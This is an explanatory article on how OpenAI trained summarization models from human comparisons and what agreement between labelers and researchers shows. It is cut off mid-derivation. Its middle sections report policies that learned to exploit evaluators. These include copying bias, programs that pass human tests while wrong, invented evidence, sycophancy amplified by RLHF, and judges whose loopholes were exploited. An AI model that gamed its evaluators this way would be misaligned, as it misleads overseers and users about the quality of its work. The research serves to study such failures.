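# How OpenAI trained its labelers after the 2019 summarization experiments, and what labeler–researcher agreement shows

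## How human comparisons train a summarizer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a method for training a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another, on tasks where no formula can measure quality. People compare several of the model's outputs and choose the best. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first is then trained to produce outputs that the second predicts people would prefer. OpenAI began applying the method to summaries in 2019. The usual automatic score for summaries, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, and it matches human opinion poorly.

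OpenAI paid workers, called labelers, to compare, rank or write outputs. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reported that the model had matched the labelers' preferences, but that these "did not always match" the researchers'. The labelers liked sentences copied whole from the source, and the model learned to copy. For its next three projects, OpenAI trained its labelers and stayed in close contact with them. The summaries got better, but the models also got bigger and the researchers changed parts of the method at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the labelers.

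### From samples to a reward model

The process starts with a language model already trained on a large body of writing to predict text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training then changes one copy of the model, called the policy and written π. Given a text x, the policy assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible summary y, so sampling from it several times gives different summaries of the same text.

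A labeler reads the text and picks the best summary. In 2019 labelers chose among four summaries, so that they could compare all four after reading the text once. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers two at a time in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The 2019 team had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but dropped them because good labelers often used the scale differently from one another, and scores drifted during training as labelers got used to the model's changing output.

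These choices train the reward model. It is a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number r(x, y) for a text and a summary. For four summaries y₀ to y₃, with b the number of the one the labeler picked, the 2019 loss is

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_0,\dots,y_3,\,b)\sim S}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

Here S is the set of collected comparisons and 𝔼 is the average over it. The fraction, a softmax, turns four scores into four probabilities that add up to one, and the one on top belongs to the summary the labeler chose. If all four scores are equal, that probability is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. If the chosen summary scores 2 and the others 0, the probability rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34. Training adjusts the reward model to make the loss small. (Ziegler and colleagues print the formula without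 its minus sign, evidently a slip, since minimizing that version would teach the model to predict the labelers' choices as badly as possible.)

With two summaries the formula gets simpler. Stiennon and colleagues write it as

$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,i)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\right]$$

where θ stands for the reward model's parameters, D for the set of comparisons, yᵢ for the summary the labeler preferred and y₁₋ᵢ for the other one. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. This is the same loss as in 2019 with two options instead of four: dividing the top and bottom of eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ) by eᵃ gives σ(a − b). Only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 0 means that the reward model expects an even split, and a difference of 1 means that it expects labelers to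 prefer the higher-scoring summary 73% of the time.

### Training the policy

The policy now writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusts the policy's parameters so that it writes higher-scoring summaries. People never read most of these summaries. In 2019, each policy trained on two million of its own summaries, compared with at most 60,000 human labels. In 2020, each trained on one million, compared with about 65,000 labels.

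The score that the policy actually trains on has a second term:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \rho(y|x)\big]$$

The new symbol ρ is the model the policy started from. For most of the 2019 summarization runs this was plain GPT-2, and in 2020 it was a model already trained to imitate human-written summaries. The difference in brackets grows as the policy becomes more likely than ρ to write a given summary. Its average over the policy's own summaries is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is why the term is called the KL penalty. The constant β sets the penalty's strength. It was 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts in 2019, and 0.05 in the main 2020 runs. At 0.05, the policy loses about 0.35 points of reward for a summary it is a thousand times as likely as ρ to write.

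Without the penalty, the policy soon learns to produce text that scores well but reads terribly. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without it to continue stories in a positive mood, the output included strings like "easily easily easily". A weak penalty causes similar harm more slowly. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies to optimize one reward model more and more strongly. Labelers liked the summaries better at first, then worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

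The cycle can repeat with fresh samples from the improved policy. Ziegler and colleagues mostly used online collection for summaries, where labels came in continuously while the policy trained and they refitted the reward model 19 times. Stiennon and colleagues switched to batched collection, sending out large rounds of comparisons and training between rounds.

### How the labelers' standard becomes the goal

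Both losses treat the labeler's choice as correct, even when it is a mistake. The reward model's loss rises as it gives more probability to any other summary.

Suppose that 70% of labels favor one style of summary over another that the researchers think better. The 2020 loss is smallest when the favored style scores higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The policy then pushes that preference much further than the labelers did. Ziegler and colleagues note that the policy with the highest possible R gives each summary a probability proportional to

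$$\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With β at 0.05, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of the favored style by about 23 million at the optimum. Real training stops before reaching the optimum. In a 2019 test with a simulated labeler, the model was still clearly short of it after two million samples. But training does move the model toward it, so a 70–30 preference among labelers can become a style the model uses nearly every time.

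Collecting more labels averages out errors that vary randomly from labeler to labeler, but if many labelers err in the same direction, the reward model only learns their shared bias more exactly. OpenAI's 2020 paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports a mild example of such a bias. Its labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models ended up writing the longest ones the task allowed.

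### The two datasets

The summarization experiments used two datasets. TL;DR, short for "too long; didn't read", contains about three million Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the person who posted it. CNN/Daily Mail contains news articles paired with the highlights published alongside them. Human-written summaries that come with a dataset are called reference summaries.

Reference summaries are not always good. For the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues cut TL;DR down to 123,169 posts, partly by removing posts with very short or very long summaries. About two thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships. The news highlights have a different problem, which shows up when they are compared with lead-3, a crude baseline that uses the first three sentences of the article as its summary. The same team looked at 20 articles for which labelers had strongly preferred lead-3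 to the highlights. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, often because the editors were writing for someone who had already seen the headline, which the dataset omits. In 10, the highlights contained information that was not in the article.

Lead-3 also gets good ROUGE scores on news because, as *Bidirectional Attentional Encoder-Decoder Model and Bidirectional Beam Search for Abstractive Summarization* (2018) points out, news stories usually put the important information first. Reddit posts are less orderly. About one in eight of those that Ziegler and colleagues held back for testing opens with a word like "hi", "ok" or "so". Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit posts partly because they found that simple copying did poorly on them.

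Lead-3 is an extractive summary, which means it consists of sentences copied from the article. An abstractive summary puts the content in new words. One article in the 2019 experiments reports that bad weather has stranded a solar-powered plane in China. A policy trained on labelers' choices copied the reporter's sentences, including the detail that an "overnight pit stop" had stretched into two and a half weeks. A model trained on the highlights instead wrote short sentences of its own, saying that the plane "has been grounded by the weather in China". Extractive methods tend to do well on this dataset in any case, and *At Which Level Should We Extract?* (2020) attributes this to the highlights being a list of bullets.

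### Measuring agreement

Researchers test whether two people apply the same standard by having both judge the same comparisons. The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which they pick the same summary as best. Some agreement happens by chance. A person choosing at random would match the other's pick 25% of the time with four options and 50% of the time with two. The 2019 labelers chose among four summaries and the 2020 labelers between two, so their raw agreement rates can't be compared directly.

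Chance-corrected agreement puts them on one. If p is the agreement rate and c the rate expected from random choice, it is

$$\frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Take two people who agree 70% of the time. On four-way comparisons their corrected agreement is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60. On two-way comparisons it is (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40, a good deal less impressive.

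The correction removes only the agreement due to chance. Even careful people agree less often when the summaries are close in quality, and near-ties are more likely in a choice among four. Labelers who share a bias will also agree with each other often, so only researcher–labeler agreement, how often a labeler and a researcher make the same pick, can show that the labelers as a group are looking for something the researchers are not.

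### The four projects

After the two summarization projects, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to whole books, mostly novels. The model summarizes short passages, then summarizes groups of those summaries, and repeats this until one summary covers the book. Labelers judged one step at a time, so they did not have to read the whole book to train the model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to the varied instructions that customers typed into OpenAI's system, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Summarization made up only about 4% of those requests. In both projects labelers also wrote demonstrations, which are example answers that the model learns to imitate before any comparisons are used. The research teams overlapped heavily,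 and Jeff Wu and Paul Christiano worked on all four projects.

| Project | Task | Model sizes (parameters) | Who labeled | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | Summarizing Reddit posts and news; continuing stories in a set style | 774 million | Workers supplied by the labeling company Scale AI | Up to 60,000 four-way comparisons per summarization model; 5,000 were enough for style |
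| Stiennon and colleagues, September 2020 | Summarizing Reddit posts | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | Freelancers from the site Upwork; workers from Scale and Lionbridge | 64,832 two-way comparisons |
| Wu and colleagues, September 2021 | Summarizing books | 6 and 175 billion | Many of the 2020 labelers | About 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons together |
| Ouyang and colleagues, March 2022 | Following written instructions | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts; rankings for about 33,000 |

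The last column mixes units. In 2022 a labeler ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs (6 for four answers, 36 for nine). The 33,000 rankings therefore contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, ignoring ties. Ouyang and colleagues used the two-way loss from 2020, averaged over all the pairs in a ranking. When they instead shuffled all the pairs together as separate labels, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, learning the particular examples instead of the general preference, because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. The 2021 total counts a demonstration the same as a comparison, although on short passages a demonstration took the labeler more than three times as long.

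The first two rows are easier to compare. The number of labels for Reddit summaries hardly changed between 2019 and 2020, and each 2020 label carried less information because labelers chose between two summaries instead of four. But the larger 2020 model had almost nine times as many parameters as the 2019 model.

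## Why the 2019 labelers rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues found that their main summarization policies, trained on 60,000 comparisons, mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences made up 71% of the sentences in summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in summaries of news articles. Before this training, GPT-2 had copied about 4% and 8% of its sentences, respectively. The researchers had built no copying mechanism into the model.

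To see how labelers liked the results, the team took 1,024 texts from each dataset and had three labelers choose between summaries from two sources, using the same instructions as in training. The majority decided. The labelers preferred the copying policy's summary to the reference summary for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They liked lead-3 even better, preferring it to the reference summary 97% and 89% of the time. (The paper prints exactly the same two figures for lead-3 against a model trained to imitate the references. One pair may be a slip, but the researchers also state in words that labelers strongly preferred lead-3 to the references.)

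The table shows these preferences alongside each model's rates of copying and accuracy. The share of copied sentences is 100% minus the share of new sentences, which OpenAI published. The researchers checked accuracy themselves on 30 texts from each dataset, counting a summary as accurate if the text supported everything in it. "Supervised" is GPT-2 trained to imitate reference summaries, and "supervised, then comparisons" is the same model trained further on 60,000 comparisons. Each cell gives the Reddit figure first and the news figure second.

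| Source of the summary | Sentences copied | Accurate summaries | How often labelers preferred the copying policy to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying policy (GPT-2, then comparisons) | 71%, 97.5% | 26/30, 29/30 | – |
| Plain GPT-2 | 3.7%, 8.3% | 6/30, 6/30 | 96%, 91% |
| Supervised | 3.1%, 16.4% | 8/30, 19/30 | 97%, 80% |
| Supervised, then comparisons | 6.0%, 30.4% | 11/30, 20/30 | 80%, 74% |
| Reference summaries | 1.1%, 3.3% | no count published | 96%, 84% |
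| Lead-3 | all | no count published | 45%, 55% lost; 40%, 60% lost |

In the last row, the copying policy beat lead-3 on 45% of Reddit posts and 40% of news articles, and lost on the rest.

The accuracy gaps between the copying policy and the other models are too large to be due to chance, even in a sample of only thirty texts. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or combined parts of different sentences into false statements. These accuracy counts are the only judgments of their own that the researchers published as results. They routinely checked the models' summaries but felt uneasy about reporting their own verdicts as data.

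The copying policy had a lower ROUGE (word-overlap) score than the supervised model on both datasets, and "supervised, then comparisons" scored higher than either model. But labelers preferred the copying policy to "supervised, then comparisons" about three times out of four.

The policy copied selectively, but this is weak evidence that labelers had taught it anything about content. Its news summaries opened with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the article began with a label such as "Winner:". On Reddit, the rate fell from 28% to 0.2% for posts that began with a word like "hi" or "so". Plain GPT-2, which labelers had not trained, already skipped such openings.

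The researchers disagreed with the labelers about the reference summaries. According to OpenAI's post, the researchers found them accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

### The written instructions

The instructions for Reddit posts are a few lines long. Labelers read the post and pick one summary, which should be useful, get the important points right, be clear to someone who hasn't read the post, and be "a good summary in general". The only fault listed is adding information that isn't in the post. The news version includes a second fault, quotations that don't appear word for word in the article.

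The instructions never mention copying or ask for the writer's own words. A copied sentence also never meets either explicit criterion for a bad summary, because its information is in the text and any quotation in it is verbatim. The requirement to cover the important points could count against lazy copying, but a labeler has to read the whole text to apply it, and news articles tend to put their important points first.

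Labelers also learned from about 100 example comparisons that the researchers had made, which may have taught them rules missing from the instructions. For instance, Ziegler and colleagues write that they told labelers to penalize redundancy, but the printed instructions for summaries contain no such rule.

An instruction about copying might have helped, since an accident in the same project suggests that a policy can learn a written rule thoroughly. For the task of continuing stories in a happy mood, the instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. One night a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy trained toward whatever labelers liked least. The error also reversed the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. By the time the researchers woke up, the policy was writing only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The reward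 model had clearly learned the rule, and copying is not much harder to recognize than explicit text.

But in 2019, a rule against copying would often have left labelers choosing among false summaries, because the models that paraphrased were wrong about most Reddit posts and about a third of news articles. More generally, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a reward model for one surface feature can push the policy toward another that is correlated with it. When developers correct for length, the most likely replacements are flattery and a confident tone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes correcting the data by adding pairs that explicitly mark the response with the unwanted feature as worse. For copying, OpenAI would have needed pairs that rank an accurate paraphrase above a copied sentence, and someone would have had to find or write those paraphrases.

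### Two explanations

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. The first is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 sometimes copied even before any training on comparisons, and its copies were accurate. Labelers had been told to penalize inaccuracy, so they chose the copies. If so, the labelers followed their instructions, and the policy learned to copy because that was the most reliable way to satisfy them.

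The researchers' check found that a GPT-2 summary had a one-in-five chance of being accurate. If that holds for each of the four summaries in a comparison, 41% of comparisons contain no accurate summary and another 41% contain exactly one. A labeler who cares about accuracy has little choice in those comparisons, and a copied summary will often be the only safe pick.

A second possible explanation is that labelers checked for copying instead of judging quality. The researchers consider this because they thought the reference summaries were accurate, so accuracy doesn't seem to explain why labelers rejected them. Checking whether a sentence appears in the text is quick, so labelers who mainly do that can get through more comparisons. OpenAI's post describes the rule as "if the summary copies, then select it."

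This second explanation is an inference from the results. Nobody observed how the labelers worked, and the researchers published no completion times or interviews with them. In the paper's abstract, the researchers wrote that the models "may be exploiting" simple heuristics, but in OpenAI's post they stated without hedging that labelers want to work as quickly as possible. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists reliance on superficial features under time pressure as a common failure in labeling, and recommends recording how long each judgment takes and flagging unusually fast ones. Completion times could have helped test the explanation here, since a labeler who only looks for matching sentences should finish much sooner than one who reads the article.

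The published figures allow a rough test of how much of the labelers' preference accuracy alone could explain. Suppose that labelers always pick an accurate summary over an inaccurate one and otherwise choose at random. Using the accuracy counts in the table, and assuming that two models make their errors independently, such labelers would prefer the copying policy to the supervised model on 80% of Reddit posts and 67% of news articles. The real labelers preferred it on 97% and 80%. Against "supervised, then comparisons", the hypothetical labelers would choose the copying policy 75% and 65% of the time, and the real labelers chose it 80% and 74% of the time. So accuracy could account for more than half of the labelers' preference beyond an even split in each case. They also liked something else about copied text, perhaps that it was easy to check or that people write better sentences than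 GPT-2 did.

Labelers must have responded to content or flow as well as copying, at least some of the time, because copying alone doesn't explain how they chose between the copying policy and lead-3. On news, both produced summaries made almost entirely of copied sentences, so labelers who checked only for copying would have had no reason to prefer either, yet lead-3 won 60 to 40. The policy copied less on Reddit, so such labelers should have favored lead-3 more strongly there, but it won by only 55 to 45.

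The rejected references are therefore the best evidence for the shortcut, but they are weaker than they first appear. Someone summarizing their own Reddit post knows things that the post leaves out, and may well put them in the summary. News highlights can have the same fault, as Stiennon and colleagues later found when they reexamined articles where lead-3 had won. Labelers who marked such summaries down were following the instructions. Both explanations are probably partly true, but we can't tell from the 2019 data how much each contributed. The researchers blame online collection, with its fast turnaround, for their failure to detect and penalize the pattern in time.

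### How training magnifies a small lean

Since training pushes a preference much further than the labelers did, they needn't have favored copying very strongly. The formula for the optimal policy, ρ(y|x)e^(r/β), shows how small a lean could have been enough. Treat copying as a yes-or-no matter, and suppose that copied text always scores higher than other text by a fixed amount Δr. If the starting model copies a share p of the time and the optimal policy a share q, then

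$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the odds of copying by e^(Δr/β). Since p and q are known, at least as shares of sentences, the equation can be run backward to find the reward advantage that would produce the change:

$$\Delta r = \beta\,\log\frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}$$

On Reddit posts, copying rose from 3.7% to 71%, which multiplied its odds by 64, from 0.038 to 2.45. The natural logarithm of 64 is about 4.15, and multiplying that by the Reddit β of 0.03 gives an advantage of 0.12. On news articles, copying rose from 8.3% to 97.5%, which multiplied its odds by about 430. With β at 0.1, the same calculation gives an advantage of 0.61.

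The units are standard deviations, because Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's summaries. An advantage of 0.12 standard deviations is tiny. If two groups of summaries had average scores that far apart but otherwise had the same distribution, their scores would overlap almost completely.

Much of the increase in copying on Reddit came from a weak penalty. With the β of 0.1 used for news, the same advantage of 0.12 would have raised copying from 3.7% to only about 12%.

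*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the same effect in terms of the share of people who prefer an output. When a share p prefers one of two outputs, the optimal policy multiplies that output's starting probability by p^(1/β). At β = 0.03, a 53–47 split among labelers multiplies the odds of the favored output by about 55, which is nearly the whole change on Reddit. Because of the rescaling, we can't tell how the 2019 labelers' choices were actually split.

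These figures are only illustrative. Training stopped short of the optimum, so the real advantage of copying was probably larger. The reward model also changed as new labels came in, and the value of copying a sentence depends on the alternatives. The starting model, and how far training moves from it, matter a great deal too. In "Supervised, then comparisons", the odds of copying only about doubled on each dataset, even though labelers would have preferred more copying.

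Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general case without assuming a fixed advantage. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.) They prove that a yes-or-no behavior becomes more common at the optimum exactly when the outputs that show it have a higher average of e^(r/β) than the outputs that don't. When β is small, this average depends mostly on the highest-scoring outputs, so a few of them can outweigh many mediocre ones. The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model shows the behavior, and training can't amplify a behavior that the model never shows.

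They then trace the reward gap back to the labelers. Under the standard model of choice behind the two-way loss, a behavior gets a higher average score when labelers favor it on average in pairs where only one output shows it. This average is over log-odds, so a behavior that labelers slightly prefer in most pairs can still get a lower average score if they strongly prefer the other output in a few.

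To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, and collected 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose with the number of samples on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher, and fell on the others. Agreement changed in the direction the theory predicted, although the proofs assume unlimited data and perfect optimization and the experiment needs neither.

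### Policies that learn evaluators' shortcuts

In a pilot study for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that people who judged computer programs mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers based a reward on this habit, giving a program 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, which was higher than that of actual correctness (0.49) and almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

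The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on this reward. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. In a second task, the model read questions about long passages, picked one of two answers and argued for it, and 35 evaluators from Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For this task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers.

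| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training, wrong programs could pass every test evaluators wrote, even when they passed fewer of the benchmark's own tests than the earlier model's programs did. The programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests even more. On the questions, the trained model got better at inventing evidence and at keeping its argument consistent.

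The evaluators were still trying. They earned twice as much for a correct verdict on a question as for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes both before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training, 558 seconds against 540. People who want to get the answer right also take shortcuts when they have little time and a lot of material, so the hurry to finish that OpenAI described may not fully explain what the labelers did in 2019.

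Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since cast serious doubt on the question-answering results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the code never showed the reward models the passage that the question was about, so the models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code also cut the policy's passages so short during training that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. When they reran the original setup, the policy learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

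Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no gain. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, though the policy no longer lost accuracy as it gained reward. So the missing text explains most of the lost accuracy, but the original result also depended on other details of the setup.

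The original team replied that they limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators don't have time to check a long text either. That is a fair description of many labeling jobs, but the 2024 paper doesn't mention the choice and presents its setup as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, the other question-answering version or the programming experiment. The programming code has a milder form of the same problem, because it cuts off about a third of the problem descriptions and limits the length of answers, which may itself encourage dense programs. The programming result is therefore the stronger of the two, but it still needs to be repeated independently.

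The critics accept the general claim that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example of extreme sycophancy. The updated model went along with a user who claimed to be God.

The copying policies of 2019 resemble the repaired experiment more than the original one. Their reward model did receive the source text along with the summary, and the number of accurate summaries rose from 6 in 30 to 26 in 30 on Reddit and 29 in 30 on news. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is a good test of its accuracy but a poor test of whether it belongs in a summary, and the policy fell short in choosing what to include.

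More recent experiments replace the human evaluators with AI judges, which makes it easier to repeat a training run many times. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first. They found that this depends on how often the starting policy already produces a given kind of bad answer, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of their 36 main training runs, and in all 12 the first flaw exploited was the one with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right flaw in only 6 of those 12. Exploitation also happened only on hard problems, where an accepted bad answer was often the only answer in its group to earn a reward.

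Copying in 2019 fits that pattern well. GPT-2 already copied a few percent of the time, labelers readily accepted copied sentences, and most of the alternatives were wrong. But a copied sentence is a much better answer than the junk answers in these experiments, so the problem is harder to notice.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether additional judges help. A model answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on its verdicts. Zhou deliberately kept its accuracy low by having it answer without showing its reasoning. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so even when three judges from different families all had to accept an answer, they passed 55% of the wrong ones.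 Making the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the given one worked far better. It then accepted about 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute.

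## What the agreement figures show

Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to judge a model using the same group of labelers who trained it. If the model wins, it has learned what those labelers reward, but they may be rewarding the wrong things. As another check, OpenAI measured how often researchers and labelers made the same choice.

### The 2019 figures

During the 2019 project, 5% of the queries went to five different labelers each (a query is one text with four outputs to choose from). After the labeling finished, the team sampled 100 of these queries, and two of the paper's authors labeled each one. They did this for Reddit summaries and for the "sentiment" task, in which the model continued a story in a happy mood, but not for news articles, where the model copied most.

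| Who made the two picks | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| An author and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two authors | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |

The paper doesn't define its error bars, but ±5% is about one standard error for 100 queries.

On sentiment, labelers matched an author more often than they matched each other, as we'd expect if everyone was looking for the same thing and the authors were more careful. But on Reddit summaries, labelers matched each other 46% of the time and an author only 38% of the time, so they seem to have had something in common that the authors didn't share.

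The body of the paper contradicts this table. It puts author–labeler agreement at 38% on sentiment and 46% on summaries, which are the table's figures for pairs of labelers. The table is more likely to be right. Each query gave ten pairs of labelers and ten author–labeler pairs, but the author–labeler pairs all depended on just two authors' picks. The author–labeler rate should therefore have the larger error bar, and in the table it does. The table also fits OpenAI's public account that summarization was the task where the labelers' preferences had differed from the researchers'.

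Even the authors agreed with each other only about 60% of the time. All four outputs came from the same model, so they were often similar, and each usually had something wrong with it. One summary might miss the point while another garbled a name, and two careful people can see both faults but disagree about which is worse. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe a summary's problems instead, since people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that each one is real.

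### The 2020 figures

Stiennon and colleagues tracked agreement throughout their project. Their labelers rated each pair of summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. To calculate agreement, the team ignored the degree of confidence and dropped any comparison on which either rater was indifferent.

The first row of the table gives the team's main figures, which come from pairs of summaries by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to imitate reference summaries. The team used these pairs because researchers had labeled more of them than of any other kind. A dash means that the team published no figure.

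| Comparisons | Two labelers | A researcher and a labeler | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two summaries by the 1.3B imitation model | 68.6 ± 1.7% | 77.7 ± 2.1% | 73.4 ± 4.1% |
| Two by the 6.7B imitation model | 70.8 ± 2.6% | – | – |
| Two by the 6.7B policy trained on comparisons | 60.4 ± 5.9% | – | – |
| Two news summaries by a 6.7B imitation model | 66.9 ± 4.3% | – | – |
| Whole training set | 72% | 73 ± 3% | – |
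| Final evaluations on Reddit posts | 73 ± 2% | 73 ± 3% | – |

The error bars are one standard error. In the main text, the researchers report the 77.7% and 73.4% figures as 77 ± 2% and 73 ± 4%.

How often people agreed depended heavily on what they were comparing. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries sampled from the same trained policy with a lot of randomness. The easiest were between an imitation model's summary and the reference summary. Researchers and labelers agreed about 65% of the time when the least proficient labelers judged the hardest comparisons, and about 85% of the time when the most proficient judged the easiest. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest (and more often when they had discussed them).

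Agreement can fall during a project without the labelers getting worse, because bad summaries become rarer as the policy improves, which makes the choice between summaries harder. The 60.4% agreement for the trained 6.7B policy may be an example, though its error bar is wide.

The 77% is the most favorable of the three researcher–labeler figures in the table. The 73% for the whole training set is a better guide to the labels the reward model learned from, because it averages over all the labelers, weighted by how much labeling each one did.

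### Comparing the two years

Researcher–labeler agreement on Reddit summaries was 38% in 2019 and 77% in 2020, but the 2019 figure is for a choice among four summaries and the 2020 figure for a choice between two. Correcting for chance gives these scores:

| Who made the two picks | Sentiment, 2019 | Reddit summaries, 2019 | Reddit summaries, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
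| A researcher and a labeler | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Two researchers | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

These scores are low by the usual standards of labeling research, where journals often ask for at least 0.6. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, argue that a fixed threshold makes little sense for subjective tasks. They note that scores of 0.3 to 0.5 are typical when people state which of two products or designs they prefer.

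Even after correcting for chance, the two years' figures are on slightly different scales, because picking the best of four summaries is harder than picking the better of two. A simple model gives a rough conversion by assuming that summary quality follows a bell curve and that each person judges each summary with some bell-curve error. Under this model, 61% agreement on four-way comparisons corresponds to about 77% on two-way comparisons, 46% to about 67%, and 38% to about 61%.

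In two-way terms, researchers agreed with each other about 77% of the time in 2019 and 73% in 2020. Labelers agreed with each other about 67% of the time in 2019 and 69% in 2020. Agreement within each group changed little, but agreement between the two groups rose from about 61% to 78%.

Some of that rise may come from how the team counted. Dropping ties removes comparisons on which people would mostly have guessed. If ties made up a tenth of the 2020 comparisons and people would have agreed on half of them, including them would lower 77% to about 74%. The team hasn't published the share of ties. The summaries also differed. In 2019 they came from plain GPT-2, and in 2020 they came from a larger model already trained to imitate people's summaries. But both differences should also affect agreement within each group, which hardly changed.

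### Noise or a different standard

Low agreement between labelers and researchers can have two causes. The labelers may be aiming at the same answer as the researchers but making more mistakes, or they may be aiming at a different answer. Collecting more labels helps only in the first case. OpenAI didn't publish a test to distinguish these causes, but its figures are enough to run one.

The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who showed in 1904 how to estimate the correlation between two quantities when both are measured with error. He divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities. Wong and colleagues adapted this to groups of people labeling the same items. They used the agreement within each group as its reliability, and the agreement between the groups in place of the observed correlation.

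It is easiest to see why this works with two options. Count a pick as +1 if it is for one summary and −1 if it is for the other. For a given comparison, let m be the average over all labelers and n the average over all researchers. If 80% of labelers would pick the first summary, m is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Two labelers chosen at random then agree with probability (1 + m²)/2, or 68%. A researcher and a labeler agree with probability (1 + mn)/2. Averaging over all comparisons and correcting for chance gives

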